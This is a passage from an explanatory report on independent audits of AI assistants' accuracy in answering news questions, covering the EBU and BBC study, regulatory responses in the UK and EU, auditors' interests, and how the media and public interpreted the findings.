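No company appears to have begun publishing accuracy rates for its news answers because of an audit. Google wrote to a UK parliamentary committee in April 2026, soon after the New York Times test, but the benchmark it cited was designed to test models without web search. OpenAI has published error rates for ChatGPT, but nothing indicates that an audit prompted it.

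### How to tell a repair from an improvement

An auditor can keep some failures secret to find out whether a company has fixed more than the questions reported to it. Suppose a chatbot fails 80 of 200 questions. The auditor reports a random 40 of the 80 to the company, withholds the rest, and asks all 80 again a month later.

Suppose auditors randomly split 80 questions that a chatbot failed, reporting 40 to the company and withholding the other 40. If the chatbot now fails two of the reported questions (5%) and 28 of the withheld ones (70%), the company has mostly repaired what it was shown. The gap is 65 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 16. Some failures would disappear anyway, because chatbots' answers vary from one run to the next and new fact-checks may have appeared online, but with a random split these influences should affect both groups about equally.

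The 12 withheld questions that the chatbot now gets right don't prove that the whole system has improved. To test that, the auditor needs 200 new questions about new events, chosen in the same way as the originals. A fall in the failure rate from 40% to 25% would exceed the margin of error for the change, which is about nine points. The new questions might be easier, so the auditor should also put both sets to other chatbots and see whether their failure rates differ by a similar amount between the two sets.

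Asking the reported questions again in different words would show how much a company's fix covers beyond the original wording. NPR had a neutral and a leading question about each false story, so it could have reported one and withheld the other. If Bing had then stopped showing a summary only for the reported wording, the likely explanation would have been that Microsoft had blocked individual queries. Auditors would need to count missing summaries separately from correct ones, because otherwise blocking would look like greater accuracy.

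### The broadcasters' toolkit

The EBU and BBC offered companies a more general guide to repairs. Their *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) sets out four requirements for a good answer to a news question:

- *Accuracy*: facts are correct and current, and quotations match the source exactly.
- *Context*: the answer includes the information and viewpoints needed to understand the issue, and conveys how certain each statement is.
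- *Opinion and fact*: the answer distinguishes the two, attributes opinions correctly and adds no views of its own that could damage trust in a cited source.
- *Sourcing*: key claims have relevant sources that users can open and check.

The toolkit then divides failures into 38 types. Fourteen concern sourcing, and six are "operational" problems, such as sounding overconfident or refusing a legitimate question. One answer can have several types of failure.

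The detail in the audits is useful because similar errors can need different fixes. Copilot's answer to CBC was that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. This accurately reflected an outdated 2023 article, so a search system that favoured newer pages might have prevented the error. ChatGPT's answer to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, in Swedish, was that Francis was the current Pope, although the source it cited named his successor. A newer page would not have helped, because the model had failed to use the correct information in its own source.

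Other errors concern the scope of a claim. ChatGPT said there were seven bird flu cases in "the UK and Europe", when that was the number for the UK alone. Perplexity told Czech Radio that surrogacy was banned in Czechia, where the law neither permits nor prohibits it. A link checker would not detect either mistake, since the problem is how the model interpreted the information.

The toolkit doesn't say how common each type of problem is, so a company can't use it to tell which fixes would help the most users. It is meant for newsrooms, researchers and the public as well as AI companies. No AI company appears to have said publicly that it has used the toolkit.

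The EBU and BBC also wanted companies to publish accuracy results by language and market. The share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% between broadcasters, so an overall figure could hide large differences. They also asked for publishers to have more control over the use of their content. The EBU and its members urged national and European regulators to apply existing laws on media pluralism, digital services and the integrity of information.

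### Britain's rules for Google

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) came close to requiring accuracy data. In October 2025, it gave Google "strategic market status" in search, which lets the CMA set rules for the company's conduct. The designation included AI Overviews and AI Mode but not the Gemini assistant. The CMA can therefore regulate Google's search summaries, which the EBU and BBC did not test, more directly than Gemini, which did worst in their study.

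In January, the CMA's *Consultation* (2026) proposed that Google explain publicly how it ensures and measures the factual accuracy of its AI search answers. Publishers had complained that they could not monitor errors themselves. The local news company Iconic Media said manual checking was impossible at scale and wanted a rapid correction process.

Google told the CMA that human raters check how well sample AI Overviews match their sources. Users and publishers can also mark an answer "Not factually correct", and Google receives hundreds of thousands of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings a day for AI Overviews and AI Mode. These reports can help Google find errors, but they can't show how often the answers are wrong, because people don't report mistakes they haven't noticed.

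In its response to the consultation, the BBC asked for figures on factual errors and citation accuracy for each publisher, and ideally for each page. It also wanted Google to alert publishers when it learned of an inaccuracy. Google objected that accuracy information would reveal commercially sensitive details, help people manipulate its systems and be of no practical use to publishers.

The CMA dropped its reference to factuality metrics in June. Its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) explains that publishing figures for Google alone could disadvantage the company, because nobody could compare them with its rivals' figures. The CMA had also seen no evidence that Google was less factual than comparable services. Google must still explain how it ensures and measures factuality, and take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately.

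The CMA cited consultation responses and Google's submissions, but none of the audits, in the part of the decision on attribution and factuality. One respondent had quoted the EBU and BBC's 45%, but that figure was for chatbots, not AI Overviews. None of the main audits available by then had compared AI Overviews with similar products on the same questions. The New York Times had tested only Google's summaries, and NPR did not test Bing's and DuckDuckGo's alongside them until July. An auditor could have made this comparison without any company disclosing its own figures.

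The EBU and BBC's results might not have changed the CMA's conclusion about factuality, because Gemini had the fewest significant failures on general accuracy of the four chatbots, although it did by far the worst on sourcing.

The new rules mainly let publishers keep content that Google collects for search out of AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini, and Google may not lower their search ranking for doing so. The CMA called this a world first. It expects Google to take more care over attribution if publishers can withdraw their content.

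The CMA decided against a dedicated complaints process for wrong attributions, partly because publishers would be able to withdraw individual pages. Withdrawing a page protects the publisher's name but doesn't necessarily correct the answer, because Google could produce the same error from another site, or a worse one if the withdrawn article was the best source.

Google had until 3 December 2026 to comply, with three more months to provide the control for individual pages, according to the CMA's *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026). *UK forces Google to offer AI search opt-out for publishers* (Stan, 2026) reported that Google would extend the controls worldwide. It is too soon to measure their effect on accuracy.

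Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, has gone less far. Its discussion paper on AI search, *The Era of Answer Engines* (2025), appeared two weeks after the EBU and BBC study and covers the effects on consumers and public service media. The paper imposes no requirements on companies and does not determine whether any particular AI search provider is a regulated search service under the Online Safety Act.

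### Action in the European Union

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. Hajdari (2026) reported in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that it was the first AI chatbot to receive this status. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional rules, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

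The Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA because of its number of users, not because of findings about its accuracy. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* gives the threshold as 45 million average monthly users in the EU.

Audits could become more relevant once OpenAI's duties under the EU's Digital Services Act apply. The company will have to assess and reduce "systemic risks", according to the Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). Under Article 34, these include harm to civic discourse and elections. A test showing that ChatGPT repeatedly gave voters the wrong deadline could therefore help the Commission judge OpenAI's risk assessment. But the Act sets no maximum error rate, so a regulator would still have to decide how many wrong answers amount to a systemic risk.

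The EU also opened an antitrust investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode in 2025. *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026), in the Chinese trade publication CBINEWS, reports that officials worried that publishers could not keep their content out of these features. This concern matches the broadcasters' demand for control, but the investigation isn't about whether the answers are accurate.

### The auditors' interests

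Publishers have a financial interest in these decisions. In the response where it asked for error rates, the BBC also called for fair payment for content and said that links to its own services matter because they affect people's willingness to pay the licence fee. Alongside its summary of the EBU and BBC results, Deutsche Welle called for regulation, a fair share of the returns from creators' content and a European AI system. Radio-Canada's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

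The trade press has also linked accuracy to publishers' income. *AI companies steal publisher traffic then undermine trust by getting answers wrong* (Ponsford, 2025) presented the EBU and BBC study as evidence that AI companies were "stealing and distorting news content". The study measured distortion, but not whether using the content was lawful or how many visits publishers had lost.

This interest could affect the results through the choice of criteria as well as through careless or hostile grading. Sourcing problems contributed most to the EBU and BBC's 45% figure, and publishers have the most to gain from better sourcing because a correct link can bring them a visitor. The criterion is still legitimate, since readers need links to check an answer. The EBU and BBC published the sourcing failure rate separately, so readers can give it less weight.

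The broadcasters' journalists graded answers without knowing which assistant had written them, so they could not easily favour Copilot over Gemini. But they knew that every answer came from an AI assistant, and could have been too strict with all four. Mixing in answers written by people, without telling the journalists which were which, would guard against this.

The error rate OpenAI reported for GPT-4o was almost the same as the one journalists found for ChatGPT, although OpenAI, unlike the journalists, had an interest in a low figure. This suggests that the journalists were not unusually strict about accuracy.

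NewsGuard and Forum AI sell services to AI companies. They can benefit from good audit results as well as bad ones, because a customer's improved score can show that the service works. Readers therefore need to know which of the tested companies are customers, especially when an auditor ranks chatbots by name.

NPR limited NewsGuard's influence on the result by grading the answers itself, though NewsGuard could still have affected it by choosing difficult stories. But the results were favourable to chatbots, even though NPR is a news organisation and had taken part in the EBU and BBC study. Full Fact also reported that many answers were reliable, although it has an interest in showing that fact-checkers are still needed.

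AI companies have at least as strong an interest in the results of their own tests, and they can choose which benchmark results to publish and when. Google argued to the CMA that it already has a reason to be accurate because it wants to offer users a good service. That reason applies to errors users notice, but many people who receive a plausible wrong answer won't know to look elsewhere. The CMA also saw some risk that Google's position in search would leave it under too little pressure to attribute sources well.

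Publishing the data and letting outsiders replicate the test helps no matter who runs it, because critics can regrade the answers or write new questions. An auditor and a company could each contribute 100 questions, agree on the rubric in advance and publish separate results for the two sets. If the chatbot failed 30% of the auditor's questions and 10% of the company's, readers would at least see how much the choice of questions mattered.

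### Auditors with access to company systems

According to Full Fact, the chief executive of Microsoft AI told the BBC in 2026 that there was now broad agreement on having independent auditors with access to companies' systems. These auditors, who could not be embedded in the companies, would verify that the systems were safe and report to regulators, academics and other outside experts.

Full Fact agreed, but argued that accepting the need for independent scrutiny does not provide it. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, is calling for new global standards, while some other governments dismiss warnings about safety. The Microsoft executive was talking about safety in general, so it is unclear whether the proposed audits would cover ordinary errors such as a wrong death toll in a news answer.

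Access to companies' internal data would let auditors answer questions that they can't answer by testing chatbots from outside. With a random sample of real, anonymised conversations, they could estimate how often ordinary users receive wrong answers about the news. Records of each search would show whether the assistant had failed to find the right page or had misread it. An auditor inside Microsoft could see whether engineers had blocked the queries NPR reported or changed how Bing produces summaries.

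But such auditors would depend on the company for their data, and confidentiality rules might stop them from publishing the answers they had graded. Being paid by the company could also create a conflict of interest. Article 37 of the Digital Services Act already requires very large services to pay for independent audits at least once a year. The Act has rules to protect the auditors' independence, but these audits check whether a company has met its legal duties and don't have to measure how often its answers are wrong.

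Outside testers can see much less than inside auditors, but they can choose questions without warning the company and publish whatever they find. They could also check an inside auditor's work. If the auditor reported that 5% of election answers were wrong, an outside team could ask the public product new, similar questions and compare the error rates.

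## What the public learns from the audits

Most people who hear about an audit probably hear only one number from it. For the EBU and BBC study, that number was 45%, the share of answers with a significant issue of any type. Only about one in six answers contained a seriously misleading factual error.

The broadcasters were the first to reword the study's results. The EBU headed its press release with the finding that assistants "misrepresent news content 45% of the time", but the 45% includes accurate answers that lacked a link, which don't misrepresent anything. When the study measured misrepresentation directly, in answers that referred to a broadcaster's content, the rate was 15%. The press release did list separate rates for sourcing and accuracy below the headline.

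### From "significant issue" to "wrong"

News agencies passed the number on to outlets around the world. Reuters' *AI assistants make widespread errors about the news, new research shows* (2025) stayed close to the press release and added that 81% of answers had some problem. It also reported that Gemini had sourcing issues in 72% of its answers, compared with under 25% for each of the other assistants, so an attentive reader could see that one product had raised the average. But Reuters left out the improvement since the first BBC study. It also said ChatGPT still named Francis as Pope "several months" after his death, when the gap was about five weeks.

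AFP's *Artificial Intelligence not reliable news source, European media study says* (2025) opened with the statement that assistants "make errors about half the time", and gave the exact definition further down. The Malaysian newspaper The Sun ran a reworded version of the story, in which assistants "provided incorrect information approximately half the time", although the figure also included answers with missing links.

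The table compares the press release with four news reports. Two of them are *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) from DW, a broadcaster that took part in the study, and Gizmodo's *AI Assistants Get News Wrong 45% of the Time, Study Finds*.

| Source | Wording for the 45% | Serious accuracy problems | Mentioned improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBU press release | "misrepresent news content 45% of the time" | 20% | Yes |
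| Reuters | "misrepresent news content in nearly half their responses" | 20% | No |
| AFP | "make errors about half the time" | One in five | No |
| DW | "misrepresent news content 45% of the time" | 20% | Yes |
| Gizmodo | "Get News Wrong 45% of the Time" | 30% (an error) | Yes |

Gizmodo made other mistakes with the numbers. It described the 81% as answers with a minor problem, although that figure includes answers with serious problems. It also wrote that almost half of the "models tested" had significant issues with the question about a trade war, when the study found such issues in almost half of the answers.

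AFP's opening statement that AI assistants make errors about half the time is roughly correct, since journalists found a significant or minor accuracy problem in 48% of answers. But AFP supported the statement with the 45% figure, which measures something else, and a reader would probably not guess that most of the errors were minor.

Other outlets overstated the findings. Tom's Guide's *45% of AI-generated news is wrong, new study warns* described answers to questions as "AI-generated news", and TechRadar's *Think you can trust ChatGPT and Gemini to give you the news?* reported that nearly half of answers contained "major errors". The trade site Journalism.co.uk used the headline *Nearly half of AI-generated answers contain an error, finds EBU-BBC report* for an article that an AI assistant had drafted and a person had edited, though the article itself gave the 45% figure correctly. Pew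 Research Center's equally short summary was more careful, reporting that 81% of answers had some kind of problem, including 45% with at least one significant issue.

None of the five accounts in the table mentioned that the broadcasters had asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own sources, a request that may have caused many of Gemini's sourcing failures. None named the model versions, and only AFP gave the test dates.

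### How long the number stayed in use

The answers were already more than four months old when the broadcasters published their results in October 2025. Çıtak (2026) still called the study "new research" in an article on the technology site Dataconomy dated 6 April 2026. The date may reflect an update to an older article, but anyone who read it that day would have taken ten-month-old results for new ones. The EBU was still citing the 45% figure in July.

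Nobody had repeated the test, so it is unclear how wrong the number had become by then. By its own figures, OpenAI's GPT-5 has a much lower error rate than GPT-4o, the model the broadcasters tested, which suggests that the difference could be large, at least for accuracy. An old result is still a useful record of the products people were using at the time. Journalists could make its age clear by putting the month of testing in the same sentence as the percentage.

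The EBU also had a reason to keep publicising the number. According to DW, it had joined other media groups in a campaign called "Facts In: Facts Out", which presses AI companies to take more responsibility for how their products handle news.

### What people believe about chatbots

On the day the study came out, the BBC published a survey of UK adults commissioned from the polling company Ipsos. According to the EBU and BBC's summary, just over a third said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries, rising to almost half of those under 35. 42% said they would trust the original news source less if an AI news summary contained errors. People held both the AI provider and the news brand responsible. Security Management's *With AI News Summaries, Verify Then Trust* misreported the 42% as the share who completely trusted AI summaries.

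A later survey seems to show the opposite. According to Press Gazette, the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report* (2026) found that only 6% of people in the UK trusted answers from AI chatbots. Across all the countries surveyed, a fifth of people did, compared with 37% who trusted the news generally.

Trust is unlikely to have fallen from more than a third to 6% in a year. The BBC asked about summaries of information, which could include a work document or a recipe, while the Reuters Institute asked about news. Most people in the second survey also had little experience to judge from, since only 4% in the UK used chatbots for news. Amy Ross Arguedas, a co-author of the report, said on the Reuters Institute's podcast in 2026 that trust was low among the public overall but "quite high" among people who used chatbots for news. Good experiences may have made users more trusting, or people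 who already trusted chatbots may have been more likely to use them.

American users are less confident. Pew Research Center's *Relatively few Americans are getting news from AI chatbots like ChatGPT* drew on a survey of 5,153 adults in August 2025. Among those who got news from chatbots, about half at least sometimes saw news they thought was inaccurate, and just 24% thought it easy to tell what was true. These answers show that many users already know chatbots make mistakes, but they don't measure accuracy, because people can miss a plausible error or wrongly doubt a correct statement. In a 2026 survey of Americans who didn't use chatbots, about three-quarters gave distrust of chatbots' accuracy as a reason for not using them, and 45% called it a major reason. Pew's figures don't show whether audits contributed to that distrust.

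Trust also depends on the source an answer cites. Reeves (2026), in *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands*, described an Ipsos survey of 1,000 people in the UK for AOP, a trade body for online publishers. More than 90% of people trusted the answer when they completely trusted the cited source, compared with around 25% when they neither trusted nor distrusted it and around 10% when they completely distrusted it. AOP has an interest in this result because it wants AI companies to recognise the value of publishers' brands, but the result is consistent with the BBC's earlier finding that people trust an answer more when it cites the BBC.

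False attributions, which were common in Gemini's answers to the broadcasters, are more harmful than missing links. Someone who trusts the named broadcaster may believe the claim without checking it, and later blame the broadcaster if it turns out to be false.

### How many people check

Figures on how often people check sources can mislead in the same way as the 45%. The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* reported that 4% of respondents in 27 markets always or often clicked through to original sources from chatbots, compared with 19% from search engines, under the subheading "Almost nobody clicks through to original sources". Those percentages include people who never use chatbots for news. Among chatbot users, the figure was 42%, according to GIJN, a network of investigative journalists. The most common reasons for clicking were to verify facts (44%)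 and to check the source (43%).

The AOP survey found less interest in links. Reeves (2026) reported in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* that 26% of ChatGPT users would click at least one media link in a response, compared with 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode. Both surveys relied on self-reports, and Ross Arguedas warned that people may misremember their behaviour or give the answer that sounds better. Either way, most people don't seem to check routinely.

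### Whether warnings help people judge answers

None of the main auditors tested how its published results affected readers. Jean Philip De Tender, the EBU's deputy director general, warned that people who don't know what to trust "end up trusting nothing at all". He was talking about the chatbots' errors, but a headline that exaggerates those errors could have the same effect.

The nearest evidence comes from experiments on misinformation. In *Real Solutions for Fake News?*, Clayton, Blair and colleagues (2020) showed people true and false headlines like those on social media. A general warning about misleading articles reduced belief in both the false headlines and the true ones. Labels on individual false headlines reduced belief in those headlines without affecting belief in unlabelled ones.

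Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) found a similar side effect in experiments in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong, reported in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*. Fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in false information, but they also made accurate information seem less credible. Of the three, news coverage is the closest to a report about an audit. Neither study tested chatbot answers, and people may react differently to a warning about a tool they have chosen and can question further.

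Whether more scepticism is an improvement depends on how often the answers are wrong. If *e* is the share of inaccurate answers, *a* the share of accurate answers that people believe, and *b* the share of inaccurate answers that they believe, then:

share of answers judged correctly = (1 − e) × a + e × (1 − b)

The next table uses invented figures for belief and assumes that 17% of answers are inaccurate.

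| | Accurate answers believed | Inaccurate answers believed | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warning | 80% | 60% | 73% |
| General warning | 65% | 45% | 63% |
| Advice on what to check | 78% | 40% | 75% |

The general warning lowers belief in all answers by 15 points. It protects people from some false answers but makes them reject many more true ones, because most answers are accurate. When trust falls equally for true and false answers, people judge fewer answers correctly overall if fewer than half are wrong. A headline that presents 45% as the share of wrong answers therefore makes general distrust look almost harmless, although based on the accuracy figure it would probably be harmful.

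The formula treats believing a false answer and doubting a true one as equally bad, but often they aren't. Someone who believes a false voting deadline may lose their vote, while someone who doubts a true one may only spend a minute checking it.

Before publishing, an auditor could test how different ways of presenting its findings affect readers. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the composite rate, the accuracy rate, a comparison with search, advice on checking answers, or nothing about the audit. Participants would then judge chatbot answers, some accurate and some inaccurate, with working links. The researchers would record which answers people believed, which links they opened and how much they trusted the news afterwards. If each person judged one answer, detecting a five-percentage-point difference between two groups would take about 1,600 people in each. Fewer would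 be enough if each person judged several.

### What readers can do with each kind of result

A composite rate such as the 45% is useful to editors and regulators because it measures how often answers fall short of a set of standards. It is of little use to readers because it combines errors that call for different responses, such as a bad link and a false death toll. Totals such as The New York Times' "tens of millions" of wrong answers an hour are even less useful to an individual reader because they depend on how many people use the product.

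An accuracy rate helps readers judge how far to rely on an answer. An error rate of one in six is acceptable for casual curiosity but too high for a decision about health or voting. However, the rate is an average over the auditor's questions, and in the EBU and BBC study some questions produced far more failures than others.

A comparison helps people choose between tools. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) presented NPR's test with NewsGuard as a comparison. The full headline limited the claim to "guarding against foreign propaganda", and the article's summary added that the AI summaries above search results did worse. A reader who sees a suspicious rumour about a war could reasonably ask a chatbot instead of relying on the AI summary, but the result would not help someone looking for a polling station.

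Advice on what to check is the easiest to follow, provided it is selective. Tom's Guide suggested that the safest prompt for breaking news might be "Take me to the original article". That makes sense for one important story, but doing so routinely would remove most of the reason for using a chatbot. Readers can't realistically check everything either, since journalists in the EBU and BBC study could spend several hours on one answer.

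The audits can show people which answers are most worth checking. Suppose someone reads 100 answers, 30 about changing stories and 70 about settled facts, and 40% of the first group and 10% of the second contain serious errors. Checking 30 answers at random would find about six of the 19 answers with errors, while checking the 30 about changing stories would find 12. Gizmodo gave its readers the information they needed to do this by reporting that assistants struggled most with fast-moving stories, complicated timelines and the difference between fact and opinion.

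A journalist could give readers an error rate and advice in two sentences: "In May and June 2025, about one in six answers from the free versions of four AI assistants contained a factual error serious enough to mislead. Nearly a third had serious sourcing problems, so check that the linked page supports the claim." The journalist could not say whether a search engine would have served readers better, because the broadcasters didn't test one.
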